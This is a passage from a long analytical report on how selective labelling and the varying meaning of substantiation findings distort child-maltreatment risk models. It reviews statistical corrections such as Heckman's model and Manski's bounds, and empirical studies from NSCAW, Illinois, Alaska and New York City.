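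Corrected accuracy figures can also be very imprecise. In the scan example, five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer. If only one had, the corrected sensitivity would be 87% rather than 57%. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients and a test with a true AUC of 0.750, with only 10% of patients getting the reference test. Over 2,000 runs, the middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860, about as imprecise as a study of 100 patients who all got the reference test. When 60% of patients got it, the range narrowed to 0.713 to 0.786. A hotline has the same problem if screeners rarely investigate low-risk reports, because a handful of findings must then represent thousands of children.

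In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) discuss their prostate cancer study, which gave 403 men three screening tests each. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy. He had it because a computer system reading his scan had flagged a lesion, so he was not typical of the group. They repeat the recommendation that a randomly chosen share of people with negative results should also have the reference test.

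### Why hotlines break both conditions

Screeners have information that the model does not. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), by De-Arteaga and others, reports that call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had direct access to both the administrative data and the content of the call before the county introduced its screening model. Two families may have identical records, but one caller describes a hand-shaped bruise and the other a messy kitchen. A screener may investigate the first report and close the second because of that difference, which the training data will not record.

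Within each recorded profile, then, s₁ is probably larger than s₀, and dropping overstates the risk. If it overstated every profile's risk by the same factor, the ranking would not change. But a nurse can probably describe an injury more precisely than an anonymous neighbour, which lets screeners separate serious from minor cases more sharply among the nurse's reports. Dropping would then overstate the risk more for children whom nurses report than for children whom neighbours report.

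Positivity fails because some reports have no chance of investigation, such as those that do not meet Kentucky's intake requirements. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely reasonable under selective labels, since the cases that people find easiest to rule out never get a label. A model can score such cases only by extrapolating from labeled ones.

In Allegheny's data, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues could predict only a small number of screen-outs with high confidence from the recorded features. A likely reason is that the data omit the call itself, so reports that a screener would never accept look the same as reports that a screener would accept at once. The small number is therefore weak evidence that positivity is a minor problem. If the county added a full account of each call, unmeasured confounding would shrink, but the positivity problem would grow because more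 reports would belong to kinds that screeners never investigate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest entering a 0 only for reports that screeners almost always close, as a compromise between zero-coding and dropping. This assumes that screeners are right when they agree, but they may all be making the same mistake.

Selective labels complicate evaluating a model as well as training it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses the evaluation problem. If a model gives a high score to a report that screeners closed, no one can tell from the records whether the model or the screener was right.

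### Heckman's correction for what the screener knew

In the 1970s, labour economists wanted to explain women's wages but could observe them only for women with jobs. A regression on those women could show a pay gap between mothers and other women even if employers offered both groups the same wages, because having children influenced which women took jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, treated this as an omitted-variable problem, in which an analyst could estimate the missing variable and add it to the regression.

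Applied to a hotline, his model has two equations. One describes screening, and the other describes an outcome such as the severity of harm on a numerical scale:

investigated if Wγ + u > 0

severity = Xβ + e

W and X are recorded features, and γ and β are their weights. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything unrecorded that affects screening and severity respectively. A frightening call raises *u*, and if the caller is right, the harm is also worse than the record suggests, so *e* is higher too. Heckman's correction assumes that *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution, with some correlation ρ. If *e* has standard deviation σ, average severity among the investigated reports is

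Xβ + ρσλ

where λ depends only on the chance that a report with that record gets an investigation. It is about 1.8 if the chance is 10%, 0.8 if it is 50% and 0.2 if it is 90%. When screeners investigate a family whose record would normally lead them to close the case, the call was probably alarming, and λ measures how alarming it was on average.

The analyst first uses all reports, investigated or not, to estimate each one's chance of investigation, and calculates λ from that estimate. The analyst then fits a regression to the investigated reports, with λ as an extra feature. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. If ρσ is zero, unrecorded information did not bias the sample, and dropping the uninvestigated reports would have been harmless. To predict the severity of a new report, the analyst uses Xβ alone.

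This correction allows for unmeasured confounding. But if the same features appear in both equations, λ is just a curved function of features already in the regression, so the correction depends on the exact shape of the assumed normal distribution, which nobody can check for reports without an outcome. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that the data identify the model only weakly in that case, and that yes-or-no outcomes such as maltreatment are even harder to model this way. The usual remedy is a feature that affects selection but has no connection with the outcome. The screener who took the call might be such a feature, if the agency assigns calls more or less at random.

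### Manski's bounds

In the following decade, Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, asked what the data show if the analyst assumes nothing about how selection works. The true rate is an average of two rates, one for the investigated reports and one for the rest:

true rate = (rate if investigated × share investigated) + (rate if not investigated × share not investigated)

The only unknown is the rate among uninvestigated reports, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible true rate, and setting it to 1 gives the highest.

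Manski applied this to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, 20% of the original group did, and if all of them had one, 59% did. The gap between these bounds is the share of men the researchers could not find, so a larger sample with the same share missing would have had the same gap.

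In Group A, the agency observes 10,000 reports, 3,450 investigations and 900 substantiations. The other 6,550 reports could all concern safe children or could all concern maltreated ones:

lower bound = 900 / 10,000 = 9.0%

upper bound = (900 + 6,550) / 10,000 = 74.5%

For Group B, the bounds are 12.0% and 57.5%. Group A's true rate could therefore be anywhere from 48.5 percentage points below Group B's to 62.5 points above it. Bounds from real data can be even wider. Virginia's figures for fiscal 2026 (105,145 reports, 8,090 investigations and 2,512 substantiations) give 2.4% and 94.7%, even if every finding was correct.

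Analysts can narrow the range by adding an assumption they find believable. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, did this early in the pandemic, when Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Without an assumption about untested people, the tests revealed almost nothing about how many people had been infected. Since people generally needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test, Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. This put the state's infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%. The upper end remained high partly because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results being wrong.

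The equivalent assumption for a hotline is that children in uninvestigated reports are, on average, at no greater risk than children in investigated ones. This narrows Group A's range to between 9.0% and 26.1% and Group B's to between 12.0% and 22.0%. The lower ends are the rates from zero-coding, which assumes that no uninvestigated child has suffered maltreatment. The upper ends are the rates from dropping uninvestigated reports, which assumes that these children have suffered it as often as investigated ones. The truth probably lies between these extremes, as it does in this example, where 9.2% of Group A's uninvestigated children and 6.6% of Group B's have suffered maltreatment. The narrower ranges still overlap, so they do not show which group is at greater risk.

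The assumption is fairly safe for reports that screeners close because the allegation is minor, but less safe for those they close because the caller did not know the family's address or because staff are overloaded. Mistaken findings would widen the range again. If a tenth of Group A's unsubstantiated investigations had missed real maltreatment, the upper bound would rise from 26.1% to 33.5%.

### Disparate censorship

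Researchers in medical prediction often zero-code, treating untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study what happens when doctors also test some groups more readily than others, a combination they call disparate censorship. Women, for example, get too few tests for heart disease, so a model trained on zero-coded data may recommend fewer tests for them in future.

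Their remedy is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to estimate a model when some data are missing. It begins with one model of the disease, trained on tested patients, and another that predicts who gets a test. It then repeats two steps:

- Each untested patient gets a provisional label, which is the disease model's current estimate of that patient's risk. Tested patients keep their real results.
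- The disease model trains again on all these labels, with a penalty that encourages its predicted risk, multiplied by the chance of a test, to match the zero-coded record.

The penalty lowers the predicted risk of untested patients, especially those who were likely to get a test. If almost all similar patients get tested, an untested patient's lack of a positive result counts as some evidence of health. The penalty has no effect if no similar patients get tested, and the method gains no information about that patient.

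Chang and Wiens tried this on simulated patients, whose true condition they knew. In one setting, doctors tested a quarter of all patients, and the group with half the disease rate was twice as likely to be tested. Across different versions of the disease, the new method had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for zero-coding and 0.815 for dropping. Dropping was less dependable, with a worst AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. Apart from a model trained on the true labels, the new method also had the smallest typical difference in accuracy between the groups.

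Chang and Wiens then used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had received the relevant blood test, so they took the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them according to invented testing rules. In the main comparison, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses.

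These results assume that the recorded features account for everything linking testing to disease. Group membership may influence who gets a test, but it must not affect the disease once those features are known. Chang and Wiens acknowledge that, under the same assumption, dropping untested patients would also give the right answer with enough data from every kind of patient. Their method mainly helps when some kinds of patient have few tests. It does not account for what a screener hears in a caller's voice, because neither of its two models includes that information.

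### Domain constraints

In Balachandar and colleagues' model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features and on unrecorded information, such as how ill the patient looks to the doctor. The chance of being tested rises with this risk and can also depend directly on recorded features, for instance because screening policy favours a certain age. Heckman's model is a special case of this one. Many combinations of parameter values fit such data almost equally well, so the researchers add facts from outside the dataset, which they call domain constraints.

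The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of disease at a figure known from other research. Under the expertise constraint, certain features, such as height, do not affect who is tested among patients with the same risk. On simulated data, both constraints generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate.

The test on real data used 54,746 women aged 45 or under from the UK Biobank, a large health study. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. Without a constraint on the overall cancer rate, the model estimated that risk rises and then falls with age, contrary to what epidemiologists know. The younger women who had mammograms were unusually likely to have cancer, and the model wrongly extended their risk to everyone of that age. Balachandar and colleagues removed this error by setting the overall rate at 2%.

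Some of the women without a mammogram returned for a later visit, so the researchers could see outcomes that selection had hidden. Of these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. Women who returned may differ from those who did not, but researchers studying selective labels can rarely check their predictions for unselected people.

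If the agency knew that 15% of all 20,000 reports, or 3,000, concerned maltreated children, it could narrow the possible rates for Groups A and B. Investigators found 2,100 of these cases, so the other 900 would be among the uninvestigated reports. If all 900 were in Group A, the rate would be 18% in Group A and 12% in Group B. If all were in Group B, the rates would be 9% and 21%. Group A's range would shrink from 65.5 percentage points to nine without any assumption about how screeners work, but the agency still would not know which group had the higher rate.

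Cancer registries count most diagnosed cases, but no agency has a comparable count of maltreatment among the children in its reports, and population surveys cover a different set of children. The expertise constraint is also hard to apply, because intake rules often treat families at the same level of risk differently. For example, Nebraska's former rule on medical professionals' reports about young children gave both age and the type of reporter a direct effect on screening. An analyst would need to find a recorded feature that screeners consider only as a sign of risk.

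### What random checks could reveal

Random selection would make most of these assumptions unnecessary. Whether it is possible depends on what exactly is unseen.

| Setting | What stays unseen | Could the decision-maker check at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | What a detained defendant would have done if released | Only by releasing people whom judges would have detained |
| Lending | Whether a rejected applicant would have repaid | Yes, by making some extra loans and accepting losses |
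| Medical testing | Whether an untested patient has the disease | Yes, if the test is safe and cheap; less easily for a biopsy |
| Child protection | Whether a child in a screened-out report has suffered maltreatment | Possible in principle, but intrusive for families and costly in staff time |

No one can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release, because the release never happened. Releasing defendants at random could not fill this gap for everyone, since some may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention people arrested for murder in New Hampshire as an example. A lender also has to make a loan to see whether it would be repaid, but the main cost is money.

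Child protection resembles medical testing if the label is maltreatment that has already happened, because an investigation could uncover the maltreatment but can't change whether it occurred. If the label is a later event such as placement, the problem is more like bail, because the investigation can change the outcome. It can lead to services that prevent a placement, or to a removal that would not otherwise have happened. Investigating randomly chosen reports would therefore show what happens to families after an investigation, but a screener deciding whether to close a report also wants to know what would happen without one.

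If the agency investigated a random 500 of the 6,550 reports it had closed in Group A, it would expect to find about 46 maltreated children. It could then estimate the group's overall rate to within about two percentage points, instead of the 65.5-point range from Manski's bounds. Even 50 checks would give a margin of about five points. These figures again assume that investigators always find the truth.

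An agency can check some kinds of report more than others. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds for the average loss in the worst cases when labels are observed selectively. It also ranks possible checks by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. By similar logic, an agency comparing two groups would learn little from checking a kind of report that it already investigates nine times in ten, and more from a common kind that it nearly always closes without investigating.

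An unannounced visit is also hardest to justify for those reports. Many contain no allegation that meets the legal definition of maltreatment, and an agency may have no authority to enter the home or interview the child. A worker sent to one of these families is also unavailable for a report that a screener considered urgent.

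## Studies of how well substantiation tracks maltreatment

Without random checks, researchers must judge the accuracy of findings indirectly. Many have compared children whose cases workers substantiated with children whose cases they investigated but did not substantiate. If substantiation separates maltreated children from the rest, the substantiated group should have more problems later.

### Later behaviour and later reports

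Hussey, Marshall and colleagues (2005), in *Defining maltreatment according to substantiation: Distinction without a difference?*, compared children whose maltreatment reports were substantiated with children whose reports were not. The study covered 806 children at four US sites, each reported between the ages of four and eight. At age eight, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly on any of ten measures of behaviour and development. There was still no significant difference after adjusting for the children's earlier functioning, earlier maltreatment and family background.

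Several things could explain this result. Workers may have substantiated cases with little regard to what had happened, or most of the children in unsubstantiated cases may also have been maltreated. All the children came from high-risk families, so poverty and other hardship may have affected their behaviour more than the maltreatment did. Services may also have helped the children in substantiated cases catch up. Drake, Fuller and colleagues (2010) report in *Substantiation*, a set of conference slides, that about 60% of families receive services after a substantiated finding and about 30% after an unsubstantiated one. Hussey and colleagues recommend that later studies control for services and use samples that represent the whole range of risk.

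The National Survey of Child and Adolescent Well-Being (NSCAW), a federal study of about 6,000 children in contact with child protection agencies, offered a more representative sample. Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, used its data on families investigated between November 1999 and December 2000. They kept the 1,820 children who had stayed at home, had no known earlier report and had complete data. The slides give the results:

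| Later event | Substantiated at first | Unsubstantiated at first |
|---|---|---|
| Any new report | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| A new substantiated report | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Foster care | 5.3% | 3.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The widest gap, in new substantiated reports, shrank once the researchers accounted for other features of the case. Children below the poverty line were about twice as likely as others to have a new report. Kohl and colleagues conclude that agencies should stop using substantiation to decide who gets services, and should keep data on every case that is not clearly mistaken or malicious.

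In the first two rows of the table, about half of the substantiated children who returned had a new substantiated report (8.1 out of 15.3), compared with a quarter of the other children who returned (4.5 out of 18.0). The first group's later cases may have been more serious. Alternatively, a worker who sees an earlier substantiation on file may find the next allegation easier to believe, in which case a model trained on later findings would partly learn how workers react to earlier ones. The groups are small enough that chance could account for some of the difference, but *Substantiation and Recidivism* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues), an older study that followed 60,000 Missouri children for 4.5 years, found a similar pattern. The two groups had new reports equally often, but the substantiated group had moderately more substantiated reports and foster care.

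Using Illinois data, Fuller and Nieto found instead that substantiated children were significantly more likely than similar unsubstantiated children to have a new report within twelve months. They began with 605,026 children reported between 1999 and 2004, and removed children with earlier investigations and cases that the agency had opened for services or foster care. After keeping one child per household and dropping incomplete records, they had 188,471 children. They matched substantiated with unsubstantiated children on age, type of maltreatment, reporter and other characteristics.

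Sample size alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the Missouri study was large too. Excluding families who received services might explain it. If services prevent some new reports and substantiated families receive more services, including these families will make substantiated and unsubstantiated cases look more alike. Unlike the study by Hussey and colleagues, all three studies also have the weakness of relying on new reports or findings, which are not independent measures of how the child fared.

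### The harm/evidence model

Brett Drake, a social work researcher, proposed an explanation for why the two groups look so similar. In his harm/evidence model, a worker substantiates only if a case passes two thresholds:

harm ≥ *h* and evidence ≥ *e*

The slides illustrate the thresholds for harm and evidence with three cases. In the first, a child has a bruise in the shape of a belt buckle and tells a credible story, and the father admits hitting the child. This case passes both thresholds. In the second, a family with a history of neglect loses a second child, and doctors diagnose possible sudden infant death syndrome. The death meets the harm threshold, but there may be too little evidence that anyone caused it. In the third, an eleven-year-old in a turbulent home keeps getting minor bruises and gives an unclear, conflicting account of them. This case could fail either threshold.

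An unsubstantiated case can therefore be much more serious than a substantiated one. Substantiated cases should still involve somewhat more harm on average, since they must all reach the harm threshold *h*, but the unsubstantiated group includes both trivial cases and serious ones that nobody could prove.

Cross and Casanueva tested the model in 2009 against caseworkers' ratings of harm and evidence in NSCAW. Drake and colleagues report that the model predicted the actual finding for 85 of every 100 children, and that evidence was a stronger predictor than harm. In 9 of every 100 cases, the worker judged that the child had suffered moderate to severe harm but did not substantiate the case. The evidence was insufficient in five of these nine cases and sufficient in four.

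Besides those four, the 15 cases that the model got wrong must include 11 substantiations in which the worker rated the harm as minor or the evidence as weak. The workers who made the decisions also gave the ratings, and a worker who has closed a case may remember the harm as less serious. The figure of nine in 100 therefore includes only harm that workers recognised and left unsubstantiated, and excludes harm they never discovered.

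If substantiation depends more on evidence than on harm, a model trained on substantiation findings may underrate families whose maltreatment leaves few marks and no witnesses, even when the harm is severe. Neither the evidence threshold nor the harm threshold measures whether a family needs help, which is what agencies often hope to learn from a risk score.

### Maltreated children in the comparison group

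Studies of the effects of maltreatment have a version of the same labeling problem, because their comparison groups often consist of children with no agency record of maltreatment. Researchers call it contamination when some of these children have in fact been maltreated.

Shenk and colleagues review three studies that measured contamination, the presence of maltreated people in the comparison group. In a sample of 2,144 young adults, 15.4% of those who had never been the subject of an official report said they had experienced maltreatment. Removing them raised the estimated odds ratios for psychiatric disorders by 22% to 32%. In a study of 514 adolescent girls, over 44% of the comparison group reported maltreatment or had a substantiated case. Removing them raised the estimated effects on obesity, teenage births, smoking and depression by 24% to 130%, and all four effects were statistically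 significant only after the removal. Among 1,354 children already at risk of maltreatment, the contamination rate was over 65%.

Contamination was even higher in the newest study, where every child in the comparison group had been investigated. *The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects* (Olson, Felt and colleagues, 2026) used the second NSCAW cohort, with three caregiver interviews over three years. Of 1,563 children with unsubstantiated cases, 1,503 (96%) had a caregiver who reported some maltreatment, leaving 60 with no maltreatment according to either the substantiation records or the caregiver interviews.

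The researchers then estimated how much maltreatment affected behaviour problems, using a scale on which the average American child scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The substantiated children scored 0.28 points higher than all the unsubstantiated children on externalizing problems, such as aggression, and 0.27 points higher on internalizing problems, such as anxiety. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The substantiated children scored 8.72 points higher than the 60 children alone on externalizing problems, a moderate effect, and 9.98 points higher on internalizing problems, a large one.

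The 96% figure counts any psychological, physical or sexual maltreatment or neglect that a caregiver mentioned at any of the three interviews, including acts after the investigation closed. A worker's finding covers only the allegation in that case, so the 96% should not be read as the share of children whom investigators failed.

Among the 1,927 substantiated children with caregiver reports, 1,851 (also 96%) had a caregiver who reported maltreatment. Caregivers' answers are therefore unrelated to workers' findings. If caregiver reports are treated as the truth, the sensitivity and specificity in the misclassification formula add up to about 1, so substantiation is no better than chance at identifying maltreatment. But caregiver reports count nearly every child as maltreated, which leaves little room for any difference to appear.

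The 60 children are also a weak basis for the corrected estimates. They were younger than the contaminated group, averaging 2.9 years against 5.5, and after weighting their effective sample size was only about 17. Their behaviour scores averaged about 44, better than the typical American child's, which is surprising in families that an agency had investigated. The same caregivers answered the questions about maltreatment and about behaviour. Caregivers who understated maltreatment may well have understated behaviour problems too, which would produce some of the gap by itself.

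The comparison between the two large groups is more reliable. After adjustment, substantiated children and the 1,503 contaminated children differed by 0.01 points on externalizing problems, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.66 to 1.68. Twenty-one years after Hussey and colleagues' study, a larger, nationally representative sample again shows unsubstantiated children doing as badly as substantiated ones. An unsubstantiated finding, coded as 0 in training data, is therefore weak evidence that an investigated child was safe.

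### Changing how the outcome is counted

Results like these have led many researchers to count all investigated reports instead of only substantiated ones. Jonson-Reid and Drake describe this as a growing practice in economics, health and social science. Some researchers count every report, including those that agencies screen out.

Parrish, Shanahan and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying sources of bias in longitudinal data linkage studies*, tested how much a measure of maltreatment built from linked records depends on how researchers assemble it. They took 1,235 children born in Alaska in 2009 whose mothers had answered a health survey. To find first reports of maltreatment before age six, they searched reports to child protection, the Anchorage police and most of the state's child advocacy centres, along with reviews of child deaths. Applications for the yearly dividend that Alaska pays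 its residents from oil revenue show which families have left the state, because nearly everyone applies.

| How the researchers counted | Children with a report before age six |
|---|---|
| All agencies, allowing for families who left | 28.3% |
| Child protection reports only, allowing for families who left | 27.7% |
| All agencies, treating families who left as still present | 25.2% |
| All agencies, accepting only exact matches between records | 20.1% |
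| Exact matches only, treating families who left as still present | 18.5% |

Adding the other agencies' records made almost no difference, because child protection records already included 319 of the 327 children with a report. Child protection could still miss a substantial share of maltreatment, because the sources overlap (professionals elsewhere must also report to child protection) and none of them covers children nobody has reported.

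The clerical decisions mattered much more, and they did not affect all families equally. About 73% of children whose births were covered by military health insurance left Alaska before age six, compared with 17% of other children. After the researchers accounted for departures, military children had 1.1 times other children's hazard of a first report. When the researchers instead assumed that departed children had stayed in Alaska and were never reported, the ratio fell to 0.7. Children of Alaska Native mothers moved away less often than children of White mothers, and the same assumption raised their hazard ratio from 3.0 to 3.3. A training table that enters a 0 for every family that moves away would contain the same errors, even though no screener or investigator had made a mistake.

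All five versions count reports, so the Alaska figures do not show how results would change if researchers used substantiation findings instead. Canadian data raise a related problem because some jurisdictions record a case as substantiated, suspected or unfounded, while others use only two categories. Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues (2009) warn in *Differentiating Between Substantiated, Suspected, and Unsubstantiated Maltreatment in Canada* that using the finding as a proxy for maltreatment can affect research conclusions. A developer whose data include "suspected" cases has to code each as a 1 or a 0, or leave it out.

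### Offices, workers and families

*Decision-making in child protective services* (Font and Maguire-Jack, 2015) analysed the second NSCAW cohort and found that agency factors strongly influenced substantiation. Workers were less likely to substantiate where the agency could offer services without a substantiation, and where it worked closely with other institutions. In some communities, a worker may substantiate partly to get a family help. Caseworker, child and county characteristics had less influence than agency factors and the family's risk factors.

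*The Organizational Context of Substantiation in Child Protective Services Cases* (Font and Maguire-Jack, 2021) used national data to explain why substantiation rates differ between counties. The standard of evidence, the availability of alternatives to investigation and the workload all predicted the rate. These factors had more influence on the substantiation of neglect and physical abuse allegations than on that of allegations of sexual abuse or of several types together. Neglect is the most common allegation, so most labels depend heavily on which office handles the case. A model covering several counties could learn these differences from any feature that identifies a county.

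Much less is known about whether two workers would agree on the same case. A real investigation normally ends in one finding, so the records contain no second finding to compare it with. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, a 2025 review of research on neglect, notes that most evidence about how workers' own characteristics affect decisions comes from invented case descriptions. Workers may judge a written description differently from a family they have met, and a supervisor often reviews real decisions. A Norwegian study, *Concerns of Parental Substance Abuse and Mental Health Problems*, acknowledges that the threshold of seriousness a concern must meet depends on how the decision-maker interprets the facts. Its data did not identify the workers, so the researchers could not measure this.

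In the Illinois data, child protection workers also substantiated more often when the police or medical staff had made the report, but reports from social service workers were most often followed by another report within a year. Police and medical staff may bring better evidence, such as an arrest or an X-ray, in which case the harm/evidence model would predict more substantiations even for the same level of harm.

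*Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals* holds the type of reporter constant, covering US reports from 2014 to 2023. After adjustment for other factors, infants had 2.66 times the odds of substantiation of older children. Infants cannot describe what happened to them, but a fracture in a baby who cannot yet walk is hard to explain as an accident, so evidence does not necessarily get stronger with age for every kind of abuse. Substantiation was also more common for children with an earlier substantiation and for those in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Black children had 14% higher odds than White children, and Asian children had 32% lower odds.

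Workers also respond to what they learn about the parents. *Domestic violence, parental substance misuse and the decision to substantiate child maltreatment* reports that, in 501,060 decisions by a large Midwestern agency between 2009 and 2013, substantiation was significantly more likely when the caseworker identified domestic violence or parental substance misuse. In *The Typology and Topography of Child Abuse and Neglect*, Debelle, Efstathiou and colleagues (2022) examined 452 children referred to the child protection team at Birmingham Children's Hospital in Britain, 65% of whose cases were substantiated. Substantiation was associated with domestic violence and earlier involvement with the authorities, but not with ethnicity.

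These associations could reflect real danger. English law covers children who are likely to suffer significant harm in future, and a violent household or a long case history is relevant to that likelihood. The associations could also arise because workers who know the history read ambiguous evidence less charitably. Either explanation would give prior contact a strong weight in a risk model, and the two cannot be told apart from the records.

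### New York's change of standard

In New York, the label's meaning changed when the law raised the standard for substantiating a report from "some credible evidence" to a preponderance of the evidence. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the social services law* applies the new standard to investigations that began on or after 1 January 2022. The New York City Bar Association's *Support for Amendments to the Administration of the Statewide Register* calls the old standard "the lowest possible evidentiary standard" for "indicating" a report, the state's term for substantiating it.

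Findings fell in New York City after the standard changed. The Administration for Children's Services' *Demographics of Children and Parents at Steps in the Child Welfare System* gives yearly foster care entries as a percentage of reported children and as a percentage of children in indicated investigations. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the share of reported children with an indicated investigation. That share was about 29% in fiscal 2022, when each standard applied for half the year. It was about 24% in both fiscal 2023, the first full year of the new standard, and fiscal 2024, and about 23% in fiscal 2025.

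New York City's substantiation rate was already falling before it dropped about five points and then stayed nearly flat. A single rule change could explain the drop and the flat line after it, but not the earlier decline. According to the Center for New York City Affairs' *Watching the Numbers 2025* (2025), the city substantiated roughly 35% to 40% of reports in the decade before the pandemic, and the share fell steadily during the pandemic. By fiscal 2024 it was 22.6%, the lowest in 25 years of records.

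The city was also sending more families to an alternative track called CARES, which cannot itself produce an indicated finding. CARES takes allegations the agency considers less urgent, such as educational neglect or poor hygiene. In 2023 it handled 10,058 cases. About a tenth of them became investigations, and 27.9% of those ended in an indicated finding, so fewer than 3% of all CARES cases led to one.

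*Examining Racial Disparities in New York City's Child Welfare System* (Dannhauser, 2026), the testimony of the city's child welfare commissioner, reports that the number of investigated families fell from 50,075 in 2017 to 34,260 in 2024. The number with an indicated investigation fell from 19,361 to 10,420, so the share indicated among investigated families dropped from 38.7% to 30.4%. Had the share stayed at 38.7%, about 13,250 families would have been indicated in 2024. By this estimate, roughly two-thirds of the decline in indicated families came from investigating fewer families and one-third from indicating a smaller share of them. The one-third may understate how much stricter workers became, because CARES removed milder cases from investigation, which should have raised the share indicated among the rest.

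The new standard is one plausible cause of that stricter judgement, but the figures cannot separate its effect from that of changes in policy and practice before 2022. The decline also did not affect every group equally. The shares below are calculated from Dannhauser's counts and cover all families who received a child protection response, including those on the CARES track.

| Families | Share with an indicated investigation, 2017 | Share with an indicated investigation, 2024 |
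|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.5% | 24.4% |
| Hispanic | 39.9% | 26.5% |
| White | 34.1% | 19.8% |
| Asian | 33.5% | 20.5% |

Hispanic families were 1.17 times as likely as White families to have an indicated finding in 2017, and 1.34 times as likely in 2024. A model trained on the 2017 records would learn a smaller difference between the two groups than a model trained on the 2024 records, and one trained on both would learn a difference somewhere in between.

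The change has already complicated claims about safety. Supporters of the commissioner pointed to a 20% reduction over five years in children who were abused or neglected again after the agency had intervened, measured by a second indicated investigation within a year. City Journal's *New York Child Services Says It's Saving Lives* (2025), an opinion piece critical of the agency, objects that either the new standard or the growth of CARES could have produced the reduction. A risk model's label can have the same problem, because with a two-year window, the label for every report from 2020 and 2021 depends partly on the old standard and partly on the new one.

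The Assembly bill that quotes the old law would allow re-examination of earlier investigations under the new standard. Re-examining a random sample of old files would give two findings on the same evidence, and comparing them would directly measure how much the standard affects the findings.

### The dispute over surveillance

Critics of child protection agencies argue that poor and Black families have more findings of maltreatment because more professionals watch them. Researchers call this surveillance bias.

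Much of the evidence comes from New York City. Gothamist's *'Deeply traumatic': Report finds NYC's child welfare agency is broken for families* (2025) reports that, according to an analysis by Legal Aid Society lawyers, nearly half of the city's Black children will experience an investigation by age 18. The lawyers partly blame the state for failing to screen calls properly. Legal Services NYC (2025) argues that Black and Hispanic women are more likely to be investigated and thus to have an indicated finding, which can keep them out of jobs. At a State Assembly hearing, state and city representatives acknowledged overreporting and racially biased reporting, according to the Center for New York City Affairs.

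In *Psychometric Evidence for Indirect Assessment of Child Abuse Risk*, Rodriguez and Silvia (2022) compared 38 mothers in Birmingham, Alabama, who had substantiated cases with 76 who had no record of maltreatment, matched on race, income, education, public assistance and age. The mothers took tests of tolerance for frustration, approval of physical punishment and other traits linked to abuse. The groups differed on only one measure, a widely used questionnaire about distress and rigidity. This suggests that the agency had identified mothers much like others in similar circumstances. With only 38 substantiated mothers, however, the study could easily miss moderate differences, and some of the 76 may have maltreated a child without anyone reporting it.

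Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues argue that surveillance has only a small effect and that racial gaps in agency records largely reflect real differences in the harm children suffer, which follow poverty. To test this, they compare the records with indicators of harm that do not depend on an agency's attention.

According to Dannhauser's testimony, a Black child in the city was eight times as likely as a White child to be in a report and investigation in 2024. Among children who were investigated, a Black child was only 1.18 times as likely to have an indicated finding. Most of the disparity therefore arises before any worker makes a finding.

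If the additional reports about Black children were mostly baseless, a much smaller share of their investigations should end in findings. Suppose the city investigates 10 of every 1,000 White children and indicates 20% of those cases, or 2 children. It then investigates 80 of every 1,000 Black children. If maltreatment were equally common in both groups, and investigators had already found every maltreated White child, they would find 2 cases among the 80, or 2.5%. But if the indication rate for Black children is 1.18 times the rate for White children, it is 23.6%, or about 19 of the 80.

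Surveillance could still explain the gap in two ways. Workers might substantiate weak cases against Black families that they would close for White ones, which is a question for studies of how agencies assign cases to workers. Or so much maltreatment in White families may go unreported that watching them as closely would turn up just as many cases. This second possibility is hard to dismiss because surveys find far more maltreatment than official records do. The agency's data cannot settle it because they cover only families with a report.

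National data on investigated children are also ambiguous. *Child Protective Services Decision-Making* (2020) found that Black, Native American and multiracial children were more likely than White children in the same state and county to have a substantiated case, though the differences were far smaller after adjusting for demographics and geography. Investigated children in counties with more poverty or more Black residents had lower odds of substantiation. This could be because people in those counties report weaker cases, as the critics hold, or because overloaded workers there close more cases for lack of time.

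Independent indicators such as child deaths and serious injuries avoid some of this circularity, because they usually come to light whether or not an agency is watching the family. If the racial gap in these events is as wide as the gap in agency records, surveillance is not needed to explain the gap in the records. The comparison works best for severe physical harm and is weaker for neglect, which was alleged for about 89% of the Alaskan children reported to child protection, because children's health also depends on housing, medical care and other things outside their parents' control.

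A risk model scores only children who have already been reported, so the racial gap in the chance of another report is more relevant to it. In Illinois, Fuller and Nieto found that White children were more likely than Black or Latino children to have a new report within a year, after accounting for age, region, type of maltreatment and reporter. This is evidence against the critics, but the study excluded families with an open service case, who see the most professionals and would be the most exposed to surveillance.

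## Natural experiments from the assignment of cases to workers

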